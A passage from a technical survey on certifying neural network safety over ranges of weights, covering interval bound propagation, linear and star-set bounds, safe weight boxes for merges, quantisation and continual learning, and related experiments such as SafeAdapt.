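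Deep networks can have far more pieces. Bartlett and colleagues describe a block of five layers and 12 units that reads off the first binary digit of a number and passes on the rest. With 20 of these blocks in a row, the last digit changes about a million times as the number goes from 0 to 1. To turn this into a path, we use two checkpoints that differ in a single weight, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. This weight passes $t$ to the first block. Feeding the digits into a network that Wurm uses to check logical formulas shows that verifying a segment on one input is co-NP-complete for deep ReLU networks. This is the same worst-case complexity class as verifying a single network on infinitely many inputs.

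An option that needs less computation is to test a finite set of points and bound how much the output can change between them. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) does this in a proof about low-loss paths. In the example above, the output changes by at most 90 per unit of $t$. Proving safety from an output of 1 would require tests no more than about 0.004 apart, which is close enough that they would also have found the unsafe models.

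If the network is small enough, an auditor with 1,000 test prompts can repeat the exact method for each one and find the failure rate on those prompts at every $t$. Extending this result to unseen prompts requires a larger statistical margin than for a single model, because the worst $t$ depends on which prompts the auditor drew. Counting pieces can help set that margin. *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks* (2025) uses a similar piecewise-polynomial structure to bound how many examples a developer needs when tuning one setting of a network, although its guarantees concern performance rather than safety.

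## How can a proof cover a whole box of weights at once?

We can prove a property for a whole box of weights by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Interval bound propagation gives every weight a lower and an upper limit, then works through the network layer by layer to find limits on the output. If every output within those limits meets the specification, every model in the box is safe. The method is sound and fast, but in deep networks its limits can be far wider than the true range of outputs, so it often fails to certify boxes that are safe.

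### Interval bound propagation, step by step

It helps to write each range as a centre and a radius, so that 1 ± 0.1 means anything from 0.9 to 1.1. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. Each input lies within $h_r$ of its centre $h_c$, and each weight lies within $W_r$ of its centre $W_c$. The layer's outputs then have

$$\text{centre } W_c h_c, \qquad \text{radius } |W_c|\,h_r + W_r\,|h_c| + W_r\,h_r,$$

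where the bars make every entry positive. To derive this, write the weights as $W_c + \Delta W$ and the inputs as $h_c + \Delta h$. Multiplying out gives $W_c h_c$ plus three further terms, $W_c \Delta h$, $\Delta W h_c$ and $\Delta W \Delta h$. The three parts of the radius are the largest sizes that these terms can have.

The whole calculation has four steps:

1. Start from the input. A single input has radius zero, and a set of inputs has a positive radius.
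2. Apply the rule to the first layer and add the range of the biases.
3. Convert the result to lower and upper limits and apply the activation function to each. This works for ReLU and any other function that never decreases, because the lowest input then gives the lowest output.
4. Repeat for each layer, then compare the final limits with the specification.

Take the two-weight network $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$ at $x = 1$, with $w_1$ in 1 ± 0.1 and $w_2$ in 1 ± 0.2. The first layer outputs 1 ± 0.1. The second layer's output has centre 1 and radius $0.1 + 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.32$, so it must lie in [0.68, 1.32]. The exact range runs from $0.9 \times 0.8$ to $1.1 \times 1.2$, which is [0.72, 1.32]. If a safe model must output at least 0.5, these bounds certify the whole box. With a threshold of 0.7, the box is still safe, but the computed lower bound of 0.68 is too loose to prove it.

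The lower limit is too low because the rule subtracts all three terms at their largest size, even though $\Delta W \Delta h$ is positive when both weights fall. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) avoid this by multiplying the limits of each weight and input in all four combinations and keeping the smallest and largest products. This four-corner rule gives the exact range in this example. The advantage of the centre-and-radius rule is that it uses only ordinary matrix products, which graphics chips compute quickly. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues put the computation needed for interval propagation at no more than four times that of running the model once.

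When the specification compares two outputs, verifiers usually bound the difference between them directly in the last step, because separate bounds can fail to prove a property that holds. Suppose a hidden value $h$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the model refuses a request when its refusal score, $2h$, exceeds its compliance score, $h + 0.8$. The separate ranges, [1.8, 2.2] and [1.7, 1.9], overlap, so they don't prove that the model always refuses. But the difference between the scores is $h - 0.8$, which is at least 0.1, so the model always refuses.

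An auditor can bound the failure rate by repeating the calculation for each test input and counting the inputs that the method fails to certify. No model in the box can fail on more test inputs than this count. Even if every individual bound is exact, the count may be higher than any single model's number of failures, because different models may fail on different inputs. As with the similar count for convex hulls, one Hoeffding margin covers every model in the box if the auditor fixes the box before drawing the inputs.

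A proof over a box of weights can also remain valid after the model is updated. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces a network's weights with intervals, and the verifier can reuse its earlier result as long as the updated weights stay inside them. Wider intervals allow larger updates but give looser bounds, so the intervals must be narrow enough for the proof to succeed.

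### Safe boxes in Bayesian neural networks

Much of this technique comes from research on Bayesian neural networks, which give each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. Running such a network means drawing a set of weights at random, so researchers wanted to know how likely the drawn weights are to give a safe network. Wicker and Laurenti's group answered this by looking for boxes of weights in which every network is safe and adding up the boxes' probabilities.

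One algorithm draws a set of weights, puts a box around it, and bounds the outputs over all the weights in the box and all the inputs in a chosen set. It keeps the box if the bounds show that every output is safe. After thousands of draws, it adds up the probabilities of the boxes it kept. This is easy when the weights are independent and normally distributed, because each box's probability is the product of one probability per weight. The boxes must not overlap, or the sum would count some networks twice. Two overlapping boxes can't be replaced with the smallest box around both, because that box would contain networks that neither check covered.

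Wicker and colleagues tested this on a collision-avoidance network with one hidden layer of 512 units, which advises a pilot to climb, descend or carry on. The table gives proven lower limits on the probability that a randomly drawn network has each property. The linear method, explained below, gives tighter limits than intervals do.

| Property, over a given set of situations | Intervals | Time (s) | Linear bounds | Time (s) |
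|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always advises a fast descent | 0.9739 | 136 | 0.9798 | 723 |
| Always advises a fast climb | 0.9701 | 117 | 0.9867 | 628 |
| Never advises a fast descent | 0.9999 | 26 | 0.9999 | 139 |
| Never advises a fast climb | 0.9999 | 26 | 0.9999 | 148 |

They also certified networks that classify MNIST handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, the proven probability was above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images. With 512 units per layer, the average proven probability was within 5% of an estimate from 500 random draws, so the bounds were fairly tight. However, the two-layer proofs allowed each pixel to change by only 0.001, compared with 0.025 for networks with one hidden layer.

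*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2023 follow-up by Wicker, Patane and colleagues, added upper limits on these probabilities. It also bounded the network's final decision, which depends on the average output over all the possible weights. The method divides weight space into boxes, bounds the output in each, and averages the bounds according to each box's probability. It verified key properties of collision-avoidance networks with about 5,000 parameters in under a second. The largest example the paper highlights is a network of 471,000 parameters that tells speed limits from warning signs, trained to resist small changes to its input. For one photograph of a speed-limit sign, the researchers proved that the network gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.81, even if every pixel value changes by up to 2/255.

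The total probability is only a claim about most models. The individual boxes are more useful to an auditor of merged models, because every model in them is safe.

Lechner and colleagues proved a single box safe using the exact constraints described in the previous section, then rejected any weights drawn from outside it. They did this because a normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so a network with normally distributed weights nearly always has some chance of drawing unsafe ones. They pointed out that even a 99.9% guarantee is not enough for millions of self-driving cars. With the first layer's weights fixed, the box extended two standard deviations either side of the average on all three of their control tasks.

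Such a box holds almost none of the original distribution's probability. The collision-avoidance network in the table has about 7,200 weights and biases. We calculate that the chance of all of them falling within two standard deviations of their averages is about $10^{-145}$, and that a single centred box would have to extend about 4.6 standard deviations from the averages to hold 97% of the probability. Sampling whole networks and rejecting those outside the box is therefore impractical, but if the weights are independent, we can redraw only the weights that fall outside their own limits.

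### Why the limits widen with depth

Interval limits get looser with each layer partly because the term $|W_c|\,h_r$ adds up the changes in a unit's inputs as if they all pushed the unit in the same direction. In a layer with 256 inputs of radius 1 and weights of 1/16 or −1/16, the rule gives each output a radius of 16, and three such layers multiply the radius by 4,096. If the input changes had random signs, most of them would cancel, and each output would typically move by about 1. The true worst case is somewhere in between, since one change to the weights can't push every unit in its worst direction at the same time.

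The second reason is that intervals don't record which values move together. Suppose two units copy the same value, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives [−0.2, 0.2].

Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, measured how much depth matters in a ten-layer MNIST classifier. They calculated how far all the weights in one layer could move without changing the predicted class, and compared this with an attack that changes the weights to make the network misclassify chosen images.

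| Layer | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified change per weight | 0.000002 | 0.000026 | 0.0003 | 0.0083 |
| Largest change made by the attack | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.073 |

Moving back from the output layer to layer 7 shrinks the certified change about 4,000-fold, but the attack shrinks by less than half. At layer 7, the attack is about 21,000 times the certified change. Looseness in the bound accounts for only part of that gap. The attack also had to keep the network's answers to other images the same, and without that requirement a smaller change might have caused the same errors. Weng's group attributes the trend both to looser bounds and to earlier layers being more fragile.

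A certified box tends to be wide for the last layers and extremely narrow for the first ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep enough network, the box can leave later updates little or no room to change the early layers.

### Tighter bounds and what they cost

Linear bounds keep some of the information that intervals lose. Instead of two numbers, each unit gets two linear functions of the weights, one that is never above its value and one that is never below. The difficult step is ReLU. If a unit's total $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

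$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

For $z$ between −1 and 3, the lines are $0.75z$ and $0.75(z+1)$. The verifier combines such lines through the rest of the network to get linear functions that bound the output. The lowest and highest values of these functions over a box are easy to calculate. In the subtraction example, both copies have the same linear function, so the difference is exactly zero.

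Weng's group used this method when only one layer's weights change. They then searched for the largest box that passes by repeatedly halving the range of possible radii. When several layers change, they use the centre-and-radius rule from the second changed layer onwards, so much of the advantage disappears. (The lower limit printed in their paper for this case adds a term that it should subtract, so anyone implementing it should derive the formula again.)

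Wicker and Laurenti's group kept linear bounds throughout, even with every layer changing. They had to bound the product of an uncertain weight $w$ and an uncertain value $h$. With lower limits $w_L$ and $h_L$, the product $(w - w_L)(h - h_L)$ can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

$$wh \;\ge\; w_L h + h_L w - w_L h_L.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $w$ and $h$, and an upper bound follows in the same way. In the collision-avoidance table, these bounds take about five times as long as interval bounds and improve the proven probabilities by at most 0.017.

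A zonotope describes a layer's possible outputs as $c + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, where each $\alpha_j$ ranges from −1 to 1. The units share the same $\alpha_j$, so the zonotope captures which values move together. A star set also allows linear constraints on the $\alpha_j$. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses star sets to verify networks whose weights vary. For a single input, the output of the first changed layer is linear in the weight changes, so a star set can represent it exactly. The ReLU layers that follow introduce some error. If a second layer also changes, the variables multiply each other, and ModelStar encloses the products in a looser, box-shaped set.

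Zubair's group compared ModelStar with Weng's method, which they reimplemented because the original code was not available. They used 200 images and an MNIST classifier with five hidden layers. When every weight in the first layer could change by 0.03% of that layer's range (the difference between its largest and smallest weights), ModelStar certified 189 images and Weng's method certified 52. When the third and fourth layers changed together, ModelStar certified all 200 images for some sizes of change at which Weng's method certified none. The two methods had similar results for changes to the output layer, since no ReLU follows it.

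The extra precision takes time and memory. On VGG19, a large image classifier, Zubair and colleagues varied all 103 million weights of one layer. At 0.01% of the range, ModelStar certified 15 of 20 images, compared with 8 for Weng's method. At 1%, ModelStar averaged two hours per image on a 64-core machine. They didn't vary VGG19's convolutional layers because the sets would have needed too much time and memory. Their experiments also use one exact input at a time, whereas Wicker's methods can cover a range of inputs and a box of weights together.

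At the opposite extreme, norm-based bounds reduce each layer to a single number. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, bound the change in the margin, which is the difference between two classes' scores. If every weight in layer $N$ moves by at most $\varepsilon$, and $N$ is not the last of the $L$ layers, the margin changes by at most

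$$\varepsilon\,\lVert z^{N-1}\rVert_1 \;\times \prod_{k=N+1}^{L-1} \lVert W^{k}\rVert_\infty \;\times\; \lVert W^L_i - W^L_j\rVert_1.$$

The first factor is the most that any unit in layer $N$ can change, where $z^{N-1}$ is the vector of the layer's inputs and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Each later layer multiplies the largest change by at most $\lVert W^k\rVert_\infty$, that layer's largest row sum of absolute weights. The last factor converts the change in the final hidden layer into a change in the margin between classes $i$ and $j$.

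The formula is simple and takes little compute, so it can be used as a penalty during training. But its bound is never tighter than the one from interval propagation, because it applies the largest row sum to every unit, while interval propagation uses each unit's own row sum. Tsai and colleagues note that the error grows so quickly through the layers that only small changes to the weights are practical. They tested the approach mainly on a small MNIST network with layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units.

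We found a flaw in the published bound for weight changes in several layers. In our counterexample, a three-layer network has input 1, first-layer weights (1, 1), second-layer weights (1, −1) and output weights 0.5 and −0.5, and every weight may move by 0.1. The original margin is zero. Changing the weights to (1.1, 0.9), (1.1, −0.9), 0.6 and −0.6 gives a margin of 0.48, but the published bound is at most 0.464. The formula estimates the largest hidden values by raising every weight. This fails when a unit has a negative weight, because its value can then rise when an earlier unit's value falls. Using interval limits for the hidden values fixes the problem.

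### Quantisation as a box

Quantisation fits this framework well because the rounded weights lie in a box around the original ones. If the 256 values available with 8 bits are evenly spaced across a layer's range, rounding moves a weight by at most 0.2% of that range.

Zubair tested a small convolutional network, varying one layer at a time. ModelStar certified all 20 test images for changes of 0.5% in the first layer and 0.2% in the second, enough to cover 8-bit rounding of either layer alone. For the next three layers, it certified all the images only up to changes of 0.03% to 0.05%, which correspond to rounding to 10 or 11 bits. Developers normally quantise many layers at once, which makes the bounds looser.

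An auditor who already has a quantised model can check it directly. A proof over a box is more useful when nobody knows yet how the weights will be rounded, or when there are many quantised versions to cover.

Certified bounds can also improve quantisation. Weng's group kept each rounded weight within a limit based on their certified radii, and test accuracy rose by around 10% for an eight-layer network that reads house numbers. They call this "certified weight quantization", but the quantised network has no certificate. They usually set the limit at the median radius over 100 training images, so it is too large for about half of them. Each radius also assumes that only one layer changes, while the procedure quantises every layer. When Tsai's group reduced weights to 2 bits, a network trained with their penalty lost only a third as much accuracy as a standard one.

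### Splitting a merge into small pieces

The obvious way to certify a convex hull is to bound the output over a box that contains it. This is sound, but the bound is usually very loose. For example, on the segment from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) in the two-weight network at $x = 1$, the output is $(1-2t)^2$, which lies in [0, 1]. The smallest box around the segment lets each weight range from −1 to 1 independently, so its output range is [−1, 1]. The negative values come from models such as (1, −1), which are not averages of the two checkpoints.

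The waste grows with the size of the layer. Suppose two checkpoints differ by $\delta_j$ in the weights leading to a unit with inputs $h_j$. Along the segment, the unit's total changes by $\left|\sum_j \delta_j h_j\right|$, but a box has to allow for $\sum_j |\delta_j h_j|$. If the terms have similar sizes and random signs, the second sum is roughly $\sqrt{n}$ times the first, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For 4,096 inputs, the box is already about 64 times too wide after one layer. (This estimate and the rest of the treatment of merges here are our own applications of standard methods.)

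A better approach is to bound the output over the mixing coefficient $t$. For a fixed input, each weighted sum in the first layer changes linearly with $t$ from its value at one checkpoint to its value at the other, so these two values are its exact bounds. Star sets can track $t$ further into the network. ModelStar already allows one variable to change many weights in fixed proportions, as a mixing coefficient does. In a larger merge, the coefficients must be nonnegative and sum to one. These constraints are linear, so a star set can include them too. If the checkpoints differ in only one layer, the star set represents that layer's output exactly. Zubair's group did not test merges.

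We can also divide the range of $t$ into short pieces and draw a small box around each. In the two-weight example, both weights equal $1 - 2t$. For $t$ in [0, 0.1] they lie between 0.8 and 1, so the four-corner rule bounds the output by [0.64, 1], which is exact. Even splitting the segment in half removes the negative values that the output never takes, because neither weight changes sign within a half.

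This also works on the example from the previous section, where tests at $t = 0, 0.1, \dots, 1$ missed a stretch of unsafe models. The output there is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2t)\,(20-50t) + 1$, and it must be at least 0.8. We bound it over each of the ten pieces between those test points. Nine have a lower limit of at least 1, so they are certified. On the piece from 0.4 to 0.5, the first factor lies in [0, 0.2] and the second in [−5, 0], so the lower limit is 0 and the piece is not certified. At the middle of that piece, $t = 0.45$, the output is 0.75, which is unsafe.

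The auditor bounds the model's outputs over each piece of the segment. If the bounds don't prove a piece safe, the auditor tests the model at its midpoint. If that model is unsafe, it is a counterexample. Otherwise, the auditor splits the piece in two and repeats the procedure on each half. If every model on the segment is safe by some positive margin, this process eventually certifies the whole segment, because the bounds approach the true outputs as the pieces shrink. Unlike the exact method based on polynomial roots, this procedure also works for activation functions that aren't piecewise polynomial.

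Looser bounds require more pieces. In Weng's table, the certified change at layer 7 is 0.000002 in either direction, so one piece can span 0.000004. If two checkpoints differed by 0.001 per weight in that layer alone, and the limit stayed about the same along the path, the auditor would need about 250 pieces per image. Changes in many layers at once would require more.

Merges of more checkpoints have more coefficients to split. With steps of 0.1 in each free coefficient, covering every average of two checkpoints takes 10 small boxes, rising to 55 for three checkpoints, 2,002 for six and about 6.9 million for twenty. Splitting the weights instead would take far more boxes, since halving the ranges of just 100 weights already gives about $10^{30}$. To allow for rounding in the stored merge, the auditor can widen each weight's range by the largest possible rounding error before calculating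 the bounds.

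## How is a large certified region found, and how are later updates kept inside it?

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues start from one trained model and search for the largest box around it that interval bounds can prove safe. They then train the model further, and whenever a weight leaves the box, they move it back to the nearest edge. The original proof covers every model produced this way, whatever the new data or training method. So far, the method has worked on small networks and on the last layers of larger ones.

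The box is a locally invariant domain, and the search aims for the largest one:

$$\max_{T}\; |T| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta \;\text{ for every } \theta' \in T.$$

Here $|T|$ is some measure of size, and $\phi$ and $\delta$ are the penalty and its limit, as before.

### Searching for the largest safe box

In the toy filter, which has two weights and is safe when they sum to at least 1, the goal is to find the largest safe box around checkpoint A at (1.0, 0.4). If the box extends $a$ either side of the first weight and $b$ either side of the second, its worst corner is $(1.0 - a,\ 0.4 - b)$, so the box is safe when $a + b \le 0.4$. Within that limit, its area is largest when $a = b = 0.2$.

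Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a real network, so Elmecker-Plakolm's group simplify it. They consider only regions of a simple shape, usually boxes. They also replace the average over all inputs with an average over a sample, and the true worst case with the upper limit $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ from interval bound propagation. If the box has limits $\alpha = (\ell, u)$, the search looks for a high value of

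$$L(\alpha, \lambda) = |T(\alpha)| + \lambda\Big(\delta - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_{\text{IBP}}\big(T(\alpha), x_i, y_i\big)\Big).$$

The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the cost of breaking the safety limit. The method, called a primal-dual algorithm, adjusts $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ in turn:

1. Compute the interval bounds for a batch of examples.
2. If the average penalty is above $\delta$, raise $\lambda$. If it is below, lower $\lambda$, but never below zero.
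3. Move the limits of the box a small step in the direction that increases $L$. When $\lambda$ is low this mostly widens the box, and when $\lambda$ is high it mostly narrows it.
4. If the box no longer contains the original weights, adjust it so that it does.

(The update formulas printed in the paper have both signs reversed for this $L$, so anyone implementing them should check.)

Step 3 needs a penalty that changes smoothly. Accuracy doesn't, because each answer is either right or wrong, so during the search the researchers use the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. They then compute a certificate for the finished box using true accuracy. This final check keeps the method sound even if the search stops early or finds a poor box, because a box that breaks the limit will fail the check.

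### Why the largest box may not be the most useful

Suppose a new task needs the toy filter's first weight to fall to 0.65. The largest box only allows it to fall to 0.8, but a narrower safe box, with $a = 0.35$ and $b = 0.05$, would have allowed the change. If the filter also had a third weight that did not affect its output, the search could enlarge the box without limit by widening that weight's range, but the extra size would not make room for any useful update.

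Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw something similar in practice. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that worked best for the next task had appeared early. They think the search was widening the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output and leaving almost no room for the weights that affect it more. Their remedy is to stop early, save the box at regular intervals and certify each saved box separately. A later update can then use whichever box suits it best.

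Another way to steer the search is to freeze some weights at their current values. The developer can freeze the weights that matter most to the current task, since changing those uses up the safety margin fastest, or look ahead by using a small amount of data from the next task to estimate which weights matter for it and freezing the rest. In 15 runs on handwritten digits from MNIST, accuracy on the second task was 20% with no freezing. Freezing 5% of the weights without lookahead raised it to 39%, and freezing 82.5% with lookahead raised it to 73%. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 points. Lookahead also requires the developer to know roughly what the next task will be, though a wrong guess makes the box less useful without making it unsafe.

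### Keeping updates inside the box

Moving a model to the nearest point in a region is called projection. For a box, it treats each weight separately:

$$\Pi(\theta)_j = \min\big(\max(\theta_j, \ell_j),\; u_j\big).$$

If training moves the toy filter to (0.7, 0.9) and the box allows 0.8 to 1.2 for the first weight and 0.2 to 0.6 for the second, projection moves it to (0.8, 0.6). The filter at (0.7, 0.9) was also safe, since its weights sum to 1.6, but it lay outside the certified box. Projection therefore undoes some harmless changes along with the harmful ones.

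A developer can project either once after training or after every training step. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues project during training, which lets the remaining weights adapt to the limits. If they have saved several boxes, they choose the one that is closest to the updated weights or gives the lowest loss on the new data.

When a model learns several tasks in turn, each task gets its own box, and later updates must stay in the intersection of all the boxes. This intersection is also a box, bounded for each weight by the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. It can't be empty if the developer projects every update into it, because the current model is in the old intersection and the new task's box is built around that model. But the intersection never grows, so the model may eventually have little room left to learn.

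Keeping some data from earlier tasks avoids this problem. The developer can then discard the old boxes and search for a new one around the current weights, checking it against every task so far.

### From a sample to every input

The certificate so far concerns a sample of inputs. Extending it to new inputs takes a Hoeffding margin, as for a single model, but now the margin has to hold for every model in the box at once. Let $g_T(x, y)$ be the highest penalty that any model in the box $T$ receives on one input. Then for every $\theta'$ in $T$,

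$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[g_T(x, y)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_T(x_i, y_i) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{2N}},$$

where the last step holds with confidence $1 - \beta$ for penalties between 0 and 1. The first inequality is true because no model can do worse on an input than the worst model does. The second concerns the single function $g_T$, which does not depend on which model the developer eventually picks. The guarantee therefore covers even a model that someone chose after seeing the test data, as long as it is in the box. Interval bounds give an upper limit on $g_T$, so we can use them in its place.

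Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also give a much wider margin based on Chebyshev's inequality, which requires only a bound on the variance. The table shows both margins for accuracy at 99% confidence, assuming the largest variance that accuracy can have.

| Test inputs | Hoeffding margin (points) | Chebyshev margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.7 | 35.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 15.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
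| 100,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Both margins require someone to fix the box before drawing the test inputs. The search breaks that condition if it uses the same inputs, because it widens the box exactly where the sample doesn't object. Suppose that prompts come in 10,000 equally common types, and that a separate weight controls how the model handles each type. A sample of 1,000 prompts will miss about 90% of the types. The search can widen the weights for all the missing types without changing the measured failure rate. The box could then have a failure rate of zero on the sample and still contain a model that fails on about 90% of all prompts. (The example is our own.)

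Elmecker-Plakolm's group say that the evaluation data should be held out during training. However, their pseudocode uses the same task data for the training step and the search for the box, and they don't describe separate data for the final certificate. Their certificates are sound for the inputs they checked, but extending them to new inputs requires a fresh sample. Checking that sample would take little computation because the method uses interval bounds.

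Two details of their method also call for a wider margin. In the language experiments described below, the search saved a box every 20 steps for 700 steps, giving up to 35 boxes. If the developer wants all 35 certificates to hold at once, the margin for 10,000 inputs rises from 1.5 to 2.0 points. The hate-speech experiments use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on hateful and harmless comments, so each group needs its own margin. With 1,000 hateful comments and 9,000 harmless ones, the combined margin would be about 3.4 points.

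The version that uses saved data draws 200 examples per task when it recomputes the box. A certificate based on only those examples would need a margin of 10.7 points.

### What the experiments certified

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested their method on Split-MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five pairs that the model learns one after another. Their network had two small convolutional layers and one dense layer, all trainable. The test had three versions. In the easiest, the model is given the pair's identity along with the image. In the second, it only has to classify each digit as odd or even, and in the third, it has to identify the digit from among all those seen so far.

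The researchers compared the method with ordinary training and with several heuristics for preventing forgetting. One of these, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks but sets no hard limit on them. When the model was given the pair, every method designed to prevent forgetting worked well. In the harder versions, accuracy fell as the number of tasks grew, but training inside the box was competitive with the heuristics and guaranteed a minimum accuracy. The researchers chart the guaranteed accuracies but don't list their values. For two tasks, ordinary training took 16 seconds and the whole procedure took 43, including 13 for the search.

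The second test, Split-CIFAR10, used small photographs and a larger network, ResNet18. After the first task, the researchers froze most of the network and updated only its last layer. (The main text describes this as a single linear layer, while the appendix describes a small multi-layer classifier.) When the task was to tell animals from other objects, accuracy was consistently better than with the heuristics, but the guaranteed minimum was lower than the accuracy the heuristics achieved. This is expected because the guarantee is for the worst model in the box, where training rarely ends.

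The remaining experiments used large language models, but only to turn text into lists of numbers called embeddings. For hate speech, the researchers trained a linear layer on embeddings from each of five models, including ones from OpenAI, Alibaba and Voyage AI, to label comments from a dataset called Jigsaw. They then certified a box of weights within which the layer keeps a minimum accuracy on Jigsaw, and updated the layer on five other datasets without leaving the box. They did the same for sentiment analysis, starting with English reviews and moving to other languages. The certified minimums were well above trivial levels, and often guaranteed much of the layer's original accuracy. Performance on the new datasets was sometimes slightly worse than without the box, and sometimes as good as or better than an EWC baseline.

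These certificates cover only the linear layer, not the language model. The embeddings stay fixed, so the researchers never had to bound the effect of changing a transformer's weights. A new version of the embedding model would change the layer's inputs, and the certificate would no longer apply. The layer only labels text, so the result gives no assurance about what a chatbot would write. The researchers say their method can accommodate arbitrarily large foundation models, which is true here because the foundation model is frozen.

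A linear layer is also the easiest case for interval bounds because the bounds are exact for each input, unlike those for a deeper network. Each class's score has its own weights, so one model in the box can have the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for all the others.

### InterContiNet and HINT

An earlier paper, *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022), introduced InterContiNet, which also gives each task a box and requires each new box to lie inside the previous one. Training first moves the centre of the box to suit the new task. It then starts with the widest box that still fits inside the old one and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen share of the normal accuracy.

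In one test, on pictures of clothing, the model reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task. With the share set at 95%, its accuracy on that task was guaranteed not to fall below about 90.5%. With the share set at only 5%, accuracy still stayed above 90% for the whole run, although the bound did not guarantee this. Real updates seem to reduce accuracy far less than the bounds allow.

Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that they compute their guarantees on the training data. They also had to avoid batch normalisation, which rescales values using running statistics, because later data can change those statistics unpredictably. On CIFAR-10 with the task known, InterContiNet averaged 72.6% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for EWC and 93.0% for Learning without Forgetting, which offers no guarantees.

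Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues improve on InterContiNet by searching for a large box instead of accepting the first one that passes, and by adding the statistical margin. They found that InterContiNet's boxes often shrank to almost nothing. InterContiNet also took 52 seconds to find a box on Split-MNIST, four times as long as their search.

Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024), in *HINT*, tried to make the search easier by moving it to a space with fewer dimensions. They gave each task a box in that space and used a second network, called a hypernetwork, to convert points in the box into weights for the main network. When the task was known, HINT reached 90.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 72.6% for InterContiNet, and 79.2% on the harder CIFAR-100, against 42.0%. With one set of weights for every task, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only about 15%.

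The guarantee is weaker, however, because learning a new task changes the hypernetwork, so the same small box can later produce different weights. A training penalty discourages this, but it is computed only at the centre and two opposite corners of each earlier box. Krukowski and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only while this penalty remains effective. Elmecker-Plakolm's group left HINT out of their comparison because it isn't strictly sound without a hard limit on the hypernetwork's changes. Someone could still certify the final weights directly, but they would lose the advantage of knowing in advance that an update will be safe.

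### SafeAdapt

*SAFEADAPT* (2026), by Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, applies the same method to agents that choose actions. It requires that the agent never take an unsafe action in its original task, whereas a guarantee about accuracy allows some mistakes. One of the tests uses Frozen Lake, a simple game in which an agent has to cross a small grid without falling into holes. The agent learns one layout and then has to adapt to another.

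The first step is to list every safety-critical state, meaning a state in which at least one action could lead directly to danger. The search then looks for a box of weights in which every model prefers a safe action in all of those states. For this it uses the total probability $q$ that the model gives to safe actions. If a state has $m$ safe actions, then the preferred action must be safe whenever

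$$q > \frac{m}{m+1}.$$

If the $m$ safe actions have a total probability $q$ above $m/(m+1)$, at least one of them has a probability above $1/(m+1)$. All the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the model prefers a safe action. With three safe actions, $q$ must be above 75%. The condition is stricter than necessary, since a model can prefer a safe action even when $q$ is lower.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

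- There are finitely many states and actions, and someone can label every unsafe action.
- Every safety-critical state has at least one safe action.
- The original model already meets the condition on $q$.
- The agent always takes the action with the highest probability. An agent that chose at random could still take an unsafe one.

The certificate needs no statistical margin because the list of safety-critical states is complete. This would not be possible for a language model, since nobody can list every dangerous prompt.

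The table shows averages over ten runs on a 4 by 4 grid. All the columns except the last concern the original layout.

| Method | Critical states handled safely | Safe episodes | Reward | Success on the new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unconstrained update | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

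After an unconstrained update, the agent still handled 88% of the critical states safely, but only 10% of its episodes were safe, because one bad decision on its usual route is enough to put it in a hole. In a second game, the agent had to avoid poisoned apples. Agents updated without constraints and agents updated with EWC both handled 93% of critical states safely, but all their episodes were safe because they never reached the states they would have mishandled.

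Staying in the box made the new layout harder to solve on larger grids. At 8 by 8, SafeAdapt remained fully safe on the original layout but solved the new one only 88% of the time. Anisimov and colleagues also note that the certificate doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach its goal. An agent that moved back and forth between two safe squares would pass. The certificate also doesn't cover safety in the new layout, where the holes are in different places.

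### Bounding the weights that training can reach

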